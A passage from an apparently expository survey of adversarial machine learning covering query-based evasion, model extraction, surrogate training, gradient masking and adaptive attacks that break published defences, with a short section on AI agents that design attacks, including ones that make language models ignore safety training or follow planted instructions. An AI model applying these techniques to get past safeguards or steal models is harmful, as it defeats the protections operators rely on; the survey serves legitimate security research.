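An attack that uses fewer queries may leave more obvious traces in the image. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia et al., 2025) compared four score-based attacks for making an image network classify photographs of cats as dogs. SimBA changes one randomly chosen pixel value at a time, and SimBA-DCT does the same with wave patterns that cover the whole image. ECLIPSE, the paper's own attack, measures the gradient at a sample of pixels and blurs the result to fill in the neighbouring pixels. It uses a surrogate to identify which parts of the picture matter.

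Panebianco and colleagues compressed the adversarial examples as JPEG files, as many websites do with uploads, and measured how much of the model's confidence in "dog" this removed. They also trained a detector to tell altered images from originals by their frequency spectra. The detector's score in the table is the chance that it ranks a random altered image as more suspicious than a random original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

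| Attack | Lost less than 0.3 of confidence | Lost less than 0.05 | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89% | 19% | 0.50 |
| SimBA | 4% | 2% | 0.63 |
| SimBA-DCT | 5% | 1% | 0.73 |
| Square Attack | 27% | 15% | 0.96 |

Square Attack needed among the fewest queries and was by far the easiest to detect. Panebianco and colleagues also asked 127 people how altered the images looked, and report that SimBA-DCT did well on this test while SimBA and Square Attack did poorly. ECLIPSE and Square Attack survived JPEG compression better, probably because their patterns are coarse and JPEG discards fine detail first.

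This experiment used a budget of 0.1, about 25/255, which is three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget and makes any attack easier to see. It also tested only one pair of classes. An attacker who saved every query as a JPEG would be searching among images that were already compressed, so compression might weaken the attack less.

### Lower bounds on the number of queries

Every query count so far comes from a particular attack, and a better attack might need fewer queries. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, ask how many queries any attacker must make. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of the data, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. The target answers each query with one of two labels. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a change for every possible input. They define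 query complexity as the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can almost always cause at least half of the errors that a white-box attacker could.

The central argument is a count. With $q$ two-way answers, the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different plans. Let $P$ be the largest share of the possible trained classifiers against which any single plan works. To succeed with probability $1 - \kappa$, the attacker needs $2^q P \ge 1 - \kappa$, and so

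$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{1 - \kappa}{P}$$

If each query returns one bit and no plan works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might have produced, an attacker needs at least 20 queries to succeed 99% of the time. The bound does not apply to score-based attacks, because a confidence score can carry many bits.

Głuch and Urbanke obtain much larger bounds for particular models, including a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. On a toy task with two parallel lines of points, an attacker who wants to cause nearly all of the possible errors needs a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. The boundary in each place depends only on nearby examples, so queries in one place reveal almost nothing about the boundary elsewhere. If the classifier were linear, the attacker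 would need only two binary searches to find two points on its boundary, regardless of the number of training examples.

Głuch and Urbanke study a small neural network with a quadratic activation function that distinguishes points on two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions. They prove that an attacker needs on the order of $d$ queries for a simplified model of the network's errors, but only conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. The real network's boundary is an ellipsoid described by about $d^2$ numbers, so they expect about $d^2$ queries to be enough.

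They also show that greater accuracy can force an attacker to make more queries. Let $\delta$ be the classifier's ordinary error rate and $\eta$ its error rate under the best white-box attack. If no input within the budget is more than $C$ times as likely as $\delta$ to be misclassified, over the random choice of training examples, then

$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{\eta}{3 C \delta}$$

The logarithm makes this a weak guarantee. In an earlier experiment, a quadratic network with 500 inputs had an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$, and a white-box attacker could raise it to one half. Even with $C = 1$, the bound is just 64 queries.

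## Probing a model to find out how it works

An attacker with many inputs to disguise can save queries by training a surrogate model on the target's outputs. Other ways of learning how the target works likewise save queries, as long as the target doesn't change in the meantime.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compares attacking a face-recognition model directly with attacking a copy of it. A known attack reconstructs a person's face from the model using about 20,600 queries per face. Copying the model took 41,216 queries, and the attack was then run on the copy. This took fewer queries in total than the direct attack for three or more faces, and about a twentieth as many for all 40 people in the training data. The attack recovered private data, but the same arithmetic applies to evasion.

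### Evasion without a full copy

An attacker may not need to know the whole model. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries an attacker needs to find an input that passes a classifier with close to the least possible harm to the attacker's goal. The attacker starts with one blocked input and one that passes. Each change to a feature is weighted by how much it harms that goal. For example, removing a product's name from an advertisement hurts the spammer more than removing most other words.

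For a linear classifier with continuous features, the attacker can measure the weights from verdicts alone:

1. Turn the blocked input into the passing one, one feature at a time. The feature that flips the verdict has a non-zero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by binary search until the input is almost exactly at the threshold, then move it one unit further into the passing side.
3. Move each of the other features until the verdict flips back. If a feature has to move by only 0.25 units, its weight is four times that of the first feature.

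The cheapest evasion then changes a single feature, the one with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this gets as close to the lowest cost as the attacker likes, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. (Under an $L_\infty$ budget the attacker would have to change many features, because none may move far.)

Words in an email are harder to probe, since each is either present or absent. Deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, but the attacker doesn't need to know this. They start from a legitimate message, list the words in which it differs from the spam, and undo every difference they can without getting the message blocked. Then they try to replace any two of the remaining differences with a single new one, and stop when no replacement gets through. The result has at most twice as many changes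 as the best possible one. If a solution with fewer than half as many existed, its most useful change would help the message get through more than the two least useful current changes combined, so another replacement would still be possible.

Lowd and Meek tried this on their two Hotmail filters with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The median result changed 23 words after 261,000 queries for naive Bayes, and 10 words after 119,000 queries for maximum entropy. Trying only the 1,000 English words most common in the training data reduced the queries to 25,000 for naive Bayes and 10,000 for maximum entropy, but raised the changes to 34 and 12 words. No result required more than 1.5 times the optimal number of word changes. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered, which were 16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy.

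This kind of probing works poorly against some classifiers. If a classifier passes only two inputs and the attacker knows the one that is less useful to them, they can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. Lowd and Meek also left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still help after its owner retrains it.

### Copying simple models exactly

Model extraction is probing that produces a copy of the model. The copy may have the same parameters, compute the same outputs with different parameters, or just give the same labels on most inputs.

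Simple models can leak their exact parameters. Logistic regression turns a linear score into a probability $p$, and the attacker can reverse that step:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

This gives the exact score, so $d + 1$ queries are enough for a model with $d$ features, as in the example with 1,000 weights. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and their copies agreed with the targets on every input they tested. When the model returned only labels, Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 queries, or 50 times as many. An attacker who accepted 99% agreement could use 827 queries, by repeatedly retraining a copy and querying the inputs it classified with the least confidence.

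Decision trees need a different method because their output changes in jumps. The attacker uses the confidence score to identify the leaf that an input reaches. They vary one feature at a time to find the range of values that leads to the same leaf, then explore the neighbouring leaves. Extracting a tree with 318 leaves took 101,057 queries. The commercial service BigML also answered queries with missing features, stopping at the first comparison that needed a missing value. This let the attacker work down from the root, which reduced the number of queries for the same tree to 29,609.

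Tramèr and colleagues used 11,125 queries to copy a neural network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters. The copy gave the same label as the original on 99.96% of test inputs. The network's equations cannot be solved directly, so the team fitted the copy by gradient descent, which may settle on parameters that differ from the original's.

### Reading a network's weights from its kinks

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) recovered the parameters of some neural networks almost exactly. Their attack works on networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is piecewise linear in its input, with kinks where a neuron switches on or off.

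The attacker picks a random line through the input space and finds a kink on it by binary search. They then measure how much the slope along each input feature changes across the kink. Only one neuron switches there, so the other neurons' contributions cancel. Suppose that neuron computes $z = 2x_1 + 6x_2 - 4$ and passes $\max(0, z)$ to the output with a weight of 5. The slope changes by 10 along $x_1$ and by 30 along $x_2$, so the attacker can tell that the neuron's weights are in the ratio 1 to 3, and the position of the kink gives the offset. The scale doesn't matter, because halving the neuron's weights and offset and doubling its output weight leaves the function unchanged.

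The sign matters, but it cannot be determined from the kink, because $5\max(0, z)$ and $5\max(0, -z)$ bend in the same way at the same place. They differ only by $5z$, a linear term that other neurons could supply. In the general case, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer, $2^{256}$ of them for 256 neurons.

Once the attacker has the first layer, they can compute its output and repeat the procedure on the second, but errors grow with each layer. An error of $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, enough to prevent recovery of the third, so Carlini and colleagues had to refine each layer before moving on. They extracted a digit classifier with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries.

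*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) removed the search over signs. At a kink, its method pushes the input in two opposite directions that strongly affect the neuron. The neuron blocks the change on its inactive side, so the output usually changes more on the active side. Evidence from 200 points was enough for most neurons. On a network with 1.2 million parameters, the method found the signs in all eight hidden layers in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. That experiment recovered only the signs, so it does not demonstrate full extraction of a network that size. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) later combined improved versions of both steps into a complete polynomial-time attack.

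An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but the decision boundary bends where a neuron switches. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, gave the first label-only method, but it again took exponential time to find the signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reduced this to polynomial time, but its experiments on trained networks used the target's internal values. In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo achieved the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They work out the signs from boundary points they already collected, so this step usually needs no new queries. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also speeds up the sign step.

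Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, recovered the 2,550 weights in the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image network. The attack took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion label queries. An earlier attack that used scores needed about 164 million queries.

| Attack | Answers used | Network | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | scores | 1 hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | all parameters |
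| Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2023) | scores | 8 hidden layers, 1.2 million parameters | signs only |
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | labels | about 100,000 parameters | an equivalent network |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | labels | LeNet-5 | both convolutional layers |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | labels | 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | all neurons except those that are almost never active |

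A ResNet-50, by comparison, has about 25 million parameters. These attacks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any real numbers as input, and faces a model that computes with high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files does not allow arbitrary real inputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules the attacks out for its own targets, larger convolutional networks that use 16-bit arithmetic. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) examines the problem of neurons that are always active, which leave no bend for the attack to find because they never switch.

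### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

For evasion, a rough copy may be enough. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a surrogate on the target's labels and relied on transfer, which works when the two models have similar gradients. Their attacker has no large dataset and doesn't know the target's architecture:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
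2. Ask the target to label them.
3. Train a surrogate on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one, add the new images to the set, and return to step 2.

The new images come from

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F_y(x))$$

where $F_y$ is the surrogate's output for the label $y$ that the target gave, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The idea is to query where the output is changing, since the surrogate needs more examples there. Surrogates trained on random noise had learned nothing useful.

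The first target was a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online service, had trained on data Papernot and colleagues uploaded. They started one surrogate from 150 standard test images and another from 100 digits they wrote on a laptop trackpad. Training the second required 6,400 labels. After six rounds of new images, the surrogates classified only 81% and 67% of digits correctly. But when Papernot and colleagues used FGSM on the surrogates to alter digits, with $\epsilon = 0.3$, MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% and 78.72% of them.

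They repeated the attack on classifiers trained by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression as the surrogate:

| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, refined method | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

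The refined method reverses the step every few rounds and, after the first rounds, extends only a random selection of the images, so the set stops doubling. Each percentage is the share of 10,000 altered digits that the service misclassified. With the logistic surrogate for Amazon, the attacker therefore used less than a tenth of a query per misclassified digit. The 800 queries cost eight cents at the price Tramèr and colleagues report, $0.0001 per prediction.

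These results were important in 2016 because they showed that an attacker could fool a hosted model using only the labels it returned. They are weaker evidence about harder targets. The perturbation budget was about 76/255, very large by later standards, and the task was to recognise handwritten digits. The rates also include digits that the services would have misread anyway, about 8% for Amazon and Google. When Papernot and colleagues trained their own model on adversarial examples with $\epsilon = 0.3$, the same attack succeeded on only 1.31% of inputs.

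### Finding out one property at a time

An attacker can also probe for a single fact, such as how the system prepares its inputs. Amazon's service divided each numeric feature into ranges and gave the model one yes-or-no feature per range. Tramèr and colleagues found the boundaries by changing a value until the output jumped. They could then prepare inputs the same way on their own machine. On a dataset about incomes, finding the ranges and the weights took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. They found the type of model by fitting a copy for each plausible type and keeping the one that matched the service's answers. An attacker can reuse the same answers to test every type.

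An attacker can use a language model's outputs to find its hidden width, the length of the internal vector $h$ from which it computes those outputs. The model typically multiplies $h$ by a fixed matrix $W$ to get a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. If $h$ has 4,096 components, the score vectors $Wh$ span at most 4,096 dimensions, even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. As the attacker collects full score vectors for more prompts, the number of linearly independent ones stops growing at 4,096. Finding the width is harder if the service returns only the top few scores.

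Knowing one setting of a model can also help an attacker choose which evasion attack to use. In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) studied classifiers that label an input by its similarity to the training examples. Their lengthscale setting determines how quickly similarity decreases with distance. Heavily optimised attacks tended to work better on models with a short lengthscale, and simpler attacks on models with a long one. Grosse and colleagues also found that configuring the model to hide which records it had trained on made its parameters easier to estimate.

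Knowing properties of the training data can also help an attacker. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes a malware classifier trained on recordings of programs as they run. An attacker who infers what the test environment looked like could use this knowledge to avoid detection.

Side channels leak information through how a model computes its answer rather than the answer itself. The simplest is response time, since a deeper network generally takes longer. But Amazon took about 100 milliseconds per query and BigML about 500, for models that need very little arithmetic, so most of that time must have been overhead. An attacker on the same machine can observe more, including the processor's cache. Carlini and colleagues cite an attack that copies a model this way without any queries, although their own attack is about a million times more precise.

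With physical access, an attacker can measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* describes a 2026 attack by Coqueret and colleagues that combines electromagnetic measurements with query-based extraction. The measurements show whether individual ReLU neurons are on or off, which helps extend the extraction to networks that are not fully connected.

### Does a better copy give better evasion?

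An attacker with an exact copy of the model can run a white-box attack, which had a large advantage in Djilani and colleagues' tests on defended networks. The evidence on how much imperfect copies help is mixed.

In Papernot and colleagues' tests of nine surrogate architectures on digits, more accurate surrogates tended to produce examples that transferred better. The correlation between accuracy and transfer was about 0.88, or 0.81 without the surrogate that had the target's own architecture. Examples from the most accurate surrogate fooled the target on 76% of inputs, while those from two of the three least accurate surrogates fooled it on less than 50%. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a surrogate's accuracy has no strong connection with transfer. On traffic signs, a surrogate that was right 60% of the time produced examples that transferred at least as well as those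 from two surrogates that were right 71% of the time. Extra rounds of training improved transfer by 3 to 9% at budgets up to 0.3 and made almost no difference at larger ones, so the very large budgets may have hidden some of the benefit of a better surrogate.

*Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) reports that attacks using a differently trained surrogate succeeded 2 to 3.4 times as often against one defence as attacks using Papernot and colleagues' method. This suggests that the quality of the surrogate matters, although the attacker in the 2018 paper also starts with more knowledge of the target.

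A faithful copy of a model can even make an attack less effective if it reproduces the model's gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues trained one model on adversarial examples with $\epsilon = 0.15$ and attacked it with $\epsilon = 0.3$. FGSM succeeded on 10% of inputs when it used the model's own gradients and on 39% when it used those of a surrogate, which had learned the model's labels without its misleading gradients. The difference reflects a weakness of FGSM more than an advantage of knowing less about the model.

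Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure copies. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues explain in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) that two networks can agree in their predictions but have different parameters. Ito and colleagues report over 98% agreement, but they measured it on random noise, not on images of digits or clothes. Evasion depends on the gradients near the inputs the attacker wants to change, and neither accuracy nor agreement on labels measures those gradients. A more direct test is to train several surrogates, send the target a few adversarial examples from each, and keep the surrogate whose examples work best.

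## Knowing the defence, and whether secrecy protects

An attacker with an exact copy of a classifier can still fail if the company has put a filter in front of it. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their defences secret. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many researchers apply the same rule to machine-learning defences, for three reasons:

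1. Attackers will sooner or later learn how a defence works.
2. A company can replace a leaked key cheaply, but not a leaked model.
3. A defence looks stronger than it is when the attacker in the test doesn't know about it.

They conclude that developers should test a defence with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of that defence. The evidence is strong for the claim about tests and mixed for the other two.

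### What can stay secret

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what a company could hold back: the architecture, the parameters, the training algorithm, the training data, any randomness in the model, and query access. They think a convincing test should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access, though the parameters may stay secret. *PIPETTE* (2026), which defends language-model agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, similarly assumes an attacker who knows the agent's architecture, input format and defence mechanism, but it tests only attacks that need no gradients.

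Some secrets are easy to uncover. The 2016 attack on Amazon's prediction service recovered its hidden preprocessing, along with the model, for 15 cents. A company that fine-tunes a public model can't hide the original weights, because the attacker can download them too. Other details stay secret longer, such as the reputation scores in a commercial malware detector.

Secrecy may also protect some defences that fail without it. Image quilting rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images before the model classifies it. Athalye and colleagues broke this defence with full knowledge of the process. They noted that it may be stronger against an attacker who lacks the exact details, but did not measure by how much.

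### Keys and models

A leaked cipher key can be replaced with another short random string, which makes the old key worthless. If a model's parameters leak, the company has to train another model, and the attacker can use the old one as a surrogate. Replacing the model still helps somewhat, because two networks with the same architecture but different random initialisations can differ greatly internally, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They judge that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

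Some defences make a fresh random choice for each input, which is meant to act somewhat like a secret key. One resizes each ImageNet picture to between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its developers thought an attack covering many combinations would be computationally impossible.

The attacker doesn't need to know which combination the model will draw. Athalye and colleagues looked for a change that works on average, using the mean gradient over several random draws:

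$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\left[\ell(t(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x \, \ell(t_i(x), y)$$

where each $t_i$ is a random resizing and placement. This technique is called expectation over transformation. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, it reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Against another defence, which randomly switches off neurons, averaging ten gradients per step was enough.

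The random draw protects much less than its 12,500 combinations suggest, because a change that fools a classifier at one image size will often fool it at another, unlike a wrong guess at a good cipher's key, which is useless to an attacker.

### Gradient masking

The evidence that tests designed without knowledge of the defence can mislead comes largely from gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Developers often cause it unintentionally. Athalye and colleagues identify three causes: operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding; randomness, which makes any single gradient unreliable; and very long computations, in which the gradient shrinks towards zero or explodes.

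Thermometer encoding is an example of the first. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 changes nothing, while raising it past 0.7 turns the next zero into a one, so the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero almost everywhere. The developers attacked their CIFAR-10 model with a version of PGD that works on the encoded values, and reported 50% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training raised this to 80%.

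Athalye and colleagues broke the defence in three steps:

1. They looked for signs of masking in the developers' own results. Adversarial examples from a different model had lowered accuracy to 67%, although the white-box attack had left it at 80%.
2. They kept the real encoding when running the model, but replaced each jump with a gradual ramp when computing the gradient.
3. They ran an ordinary gradient attack with the new gradient.

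Accuracy fell to 1% at about half the original perturbation budget of 8/255 and to zero at the full budget. The adversarially trained version's accuracy dropped from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The developers had trained their model against an attack that rarely found its weak points, so it had not learned to resist a better one.

The general technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation. It is even simpler for a preprocessor $g$ that leaves the image almost unchanged, such as JPEG compression. The attacker treats the derivative of $g$ as 1:

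$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x = \hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker compresses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the compressed version, and uses that gradient to change the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
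| Thermometer encoding | turns pixel values into ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | compresses or rebuilds the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | changes the image's size and position | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards a more probable one | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences presented at a major 2018 conference with a claim of white-box robustness but no proof, so they had not singled out weak ones. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove the robustness claimed for them.

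A developer can look for several warning signs:

- One gradient step works better than many.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.
- The attack sometimes fails even with an unlimited budget.

Habibi and colleagues' 2026 defence gave the second of these signs when a transfer attack lowered its accuracy more than AutoAttack had.

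### When masking only raises the cost

k-Winners-Take-All, a later defence, masked gradients deliberately. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which values survive, so the scores change abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps and found adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image at each step to find the overall slope. After 100 steps, accuracy fell from the reported 13.1% to zero. For a version with adversarial training, it fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

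That attack computes about 2 million gradients per image, compared with a few dozen for an ordinary PGD attack. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust merely because it takes longer to attack, even ten times longer. This is right about whether adversarial examples exist, but less convincing about attackers, who have limited time and money. Still, anyone with a few graphics cards can compute 2 million gradients on a small network.

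### Knowing what a detector measures

Tests can mislead for reasons other than masking. By 2020 most developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 published defences they examined using well-known techniques, and reduced most to the accuracy of an undefended model. Developers had often tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without redesigning the attack for their own.

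One of the 13 was a detector that adds random noise to an image and watches how the scores change. Its developers assumed that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. They reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. For the predicted class $y$ and any other class $i$, the detector computes

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\right]}_{\text{scores under noise}} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{\text{confidence without noise}}$$

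where $z$ stands for the model's scores and $\delta$ is the noise. It rejects the image if the sum is too high for any class.

Tramèr and colleagues asked why existing attacks trigger this test. PGD makes the model unusually confident in the wrong answer, which raises the second term. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just past the decision boundary, where noise often changes the prediction, so the first term is high. An adversarial example would escape detection if the model's confidence and its stability under noise were about the same as for an ordinary picture.

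They therefore chose an ordinary picture $x_t$ from another class and changed the input until its scores matched, by minimising

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This always fooled the classifier, but the detector caught 17% of the examples, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. After the attackers averaged the same objective over random noise, the detector caught none, although it rejects a few ordinary images. The developers had also tried averaging, but combined it with PGD's usual objective, which still made the model overconfident.

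Working out the attack required a close reading of the detector, which a secret formula would have prevented. But Tramèr and colleagues found that making an attack image's scores match those of an ordinary picture works against several defences, so an attacker who only suspects there is a detector could still try it.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences from papers accepted by major conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, so the sample is not random. The researchers stress that some of the underlying techniques might still be useful. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them. One of its early examples is a set of ten detectors, all of which Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017.

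### A classifier trained by reward

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error from masking can still be. The researchers trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the model guesses a class, at random half the time, and receives a reward if the guess is right. They compared this with ordinary training, and combined each method with a mild form of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under attack for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

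| Attack | Ordinary | Ordinary, adversarial | Reward | Reward, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the model itself | 5.0% | 5.0% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| APGD with cross-entropy, from AutoAttack | 15.4% | 24.9% | 16.7% | 36.3% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 19.6% | 12.0% | 32.4% |
| Transfer from the ordinary model | not a transfer | 9.5% | 8.3% | 30.9% |

Reward training seems to make the network about eleven times as accurate under PGD, but the advantage almost disappears under APGD and Square Attack. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary model reduce the reward-trained model's accuracy to 8.3%, so an attacker without its parameters does far better than one who runs PGD on it. Zou and colleagues conclude that reward training disrupts the search for adversarial examples without removing them. Successive gradients pointed in much the same direction during an attack on the ordinary network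 (cosine about 0.8) but slightly against each other on the reward-trained one (about −0.2), so PGD kept partly undoing its own steps.

The PGD budget should also have raised suspicion. It was 7 in the $L_2$ norm, or about 32/255 per pixel value if spread evenly, which is four times the usual $L_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10. An attack that fails on more than half of the images with a budget that large is probably missing adversarial examples that exist.

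Zou and colleagues make a stronger case for combining reward and adversarial training, since the combined model also did best against Square Attack, which uses no gradients. However, the combined model masks its gradients too. PGD examples computed on it left it with 46.9% accuracy, but examples computed on the ordinary adversarially trained model left it with 22.6%. An attack designed for the combined model might lower its accuracy further.

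Gradient masking gives little protection against uninformed attackers, because they never had the target's gradients. They use a surrogate model or query the target, and both methods worked well on the reward-trained network. Masking mainly hinders an attacker who has the parameters but applies a standard attack without investigating why it fails.

### AI agents that design attacks

Even a public defence may be safe in practice if few people have the skill to break it. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences they studied. AutoAttack automates part of the process, but it uses the same settings for every model.

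*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write attacks on published defences. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if its attack reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its original level. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 in simplified code from a course on attacking such models. The agent first gets the defended model to run, then makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and extends the attack to many steps.

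In the first version, the best agent for the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences running, made 22 differentiable and broke 11. Some failures were unrelated to security, as no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow. Others came from the difficulty that Athalye and colleagues had described, and the agents never found the right fix when gradients existed but pointed the wrong way. Giving the agents the paper that described the defence did not help, and giving them a published paper on how to break it made no significant difference. They had the relevant knowledge but lacked the skill to use it. Each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

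In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research-code defences. Their best combination of agents broke 37% of those and 87% of the simplified ones. The models used are now well behind the best available, so agents in late 2026 can do at least this well.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods for getting language models to ignore their safety training or follow planted instructions. The paper proposes that any new defence should, at a minimum, withstand attacks by such agents. These results undermine the claim that only an expert can design an attack against a particular defence, though each defence may still need its own attack.

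### Attackers who take the easy way

Many real attackers, like those in the phishing study that NIST describes, use simple tricks instead of gradients. If most attacks are like this, a test in which the attacker fully knows the defence is a poor predictor of how many will succeed next month. A secret filter might stop many of them, and a company can reasonably value that.

Such a company would still need a different test to show that the filter works, using its real attackers' tricks and updating them as the attackers change. Secrecy would also protect the filter only until someone found and shared a way past it.

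### When the attacker has to guess

The best direct evidence in favour of secrecy comes from transfer attacks. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 image models, using 18 of the models as surrogates and the rest as targets. On average, attacks worked better when surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended, which agrees with Djilani and colleagues' results. With VNI-FGSM, a relative of VMI-FGSM, the average error rates on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255 were:

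| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 24.22% | 28.34% |
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If a company keeps its model's defence secret and the attacker wrongly assumes that there is none, the error rate is 30.01% instead of 36.41%, a reduction of 6.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the same mistake would reduce the error rate by 13.8 points.

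A cleverer attacker would think about what the company is likely to do. Fenaux and colleagues model this with two games, in which the attacker wants a high error rate and the company wants a low one. In one of them, the leader-follower game, the company chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. An undefended model would lead to an error rate of 58.16% and a defended one to 36.41%, so the company chooses the defended model.

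In the simultaneous game, the attacker has to choose a surrogate without knowing the company's choice. The company can now gain by being unpredictable. Let $q$ be the probability that it uses an undefended model. The attacker does equally well with either surrogate when

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

which gives $q = 0.215$. Both sides of the equation then equal 36.07%. A similar calculation for the attacker gives a 5.3% chance of using the undefended surrogate. Against an attacker who plays well, secrecy is therefore worth $36.41 - 36.07 = 0.34$ points, or 17 of the 5,000 test images.

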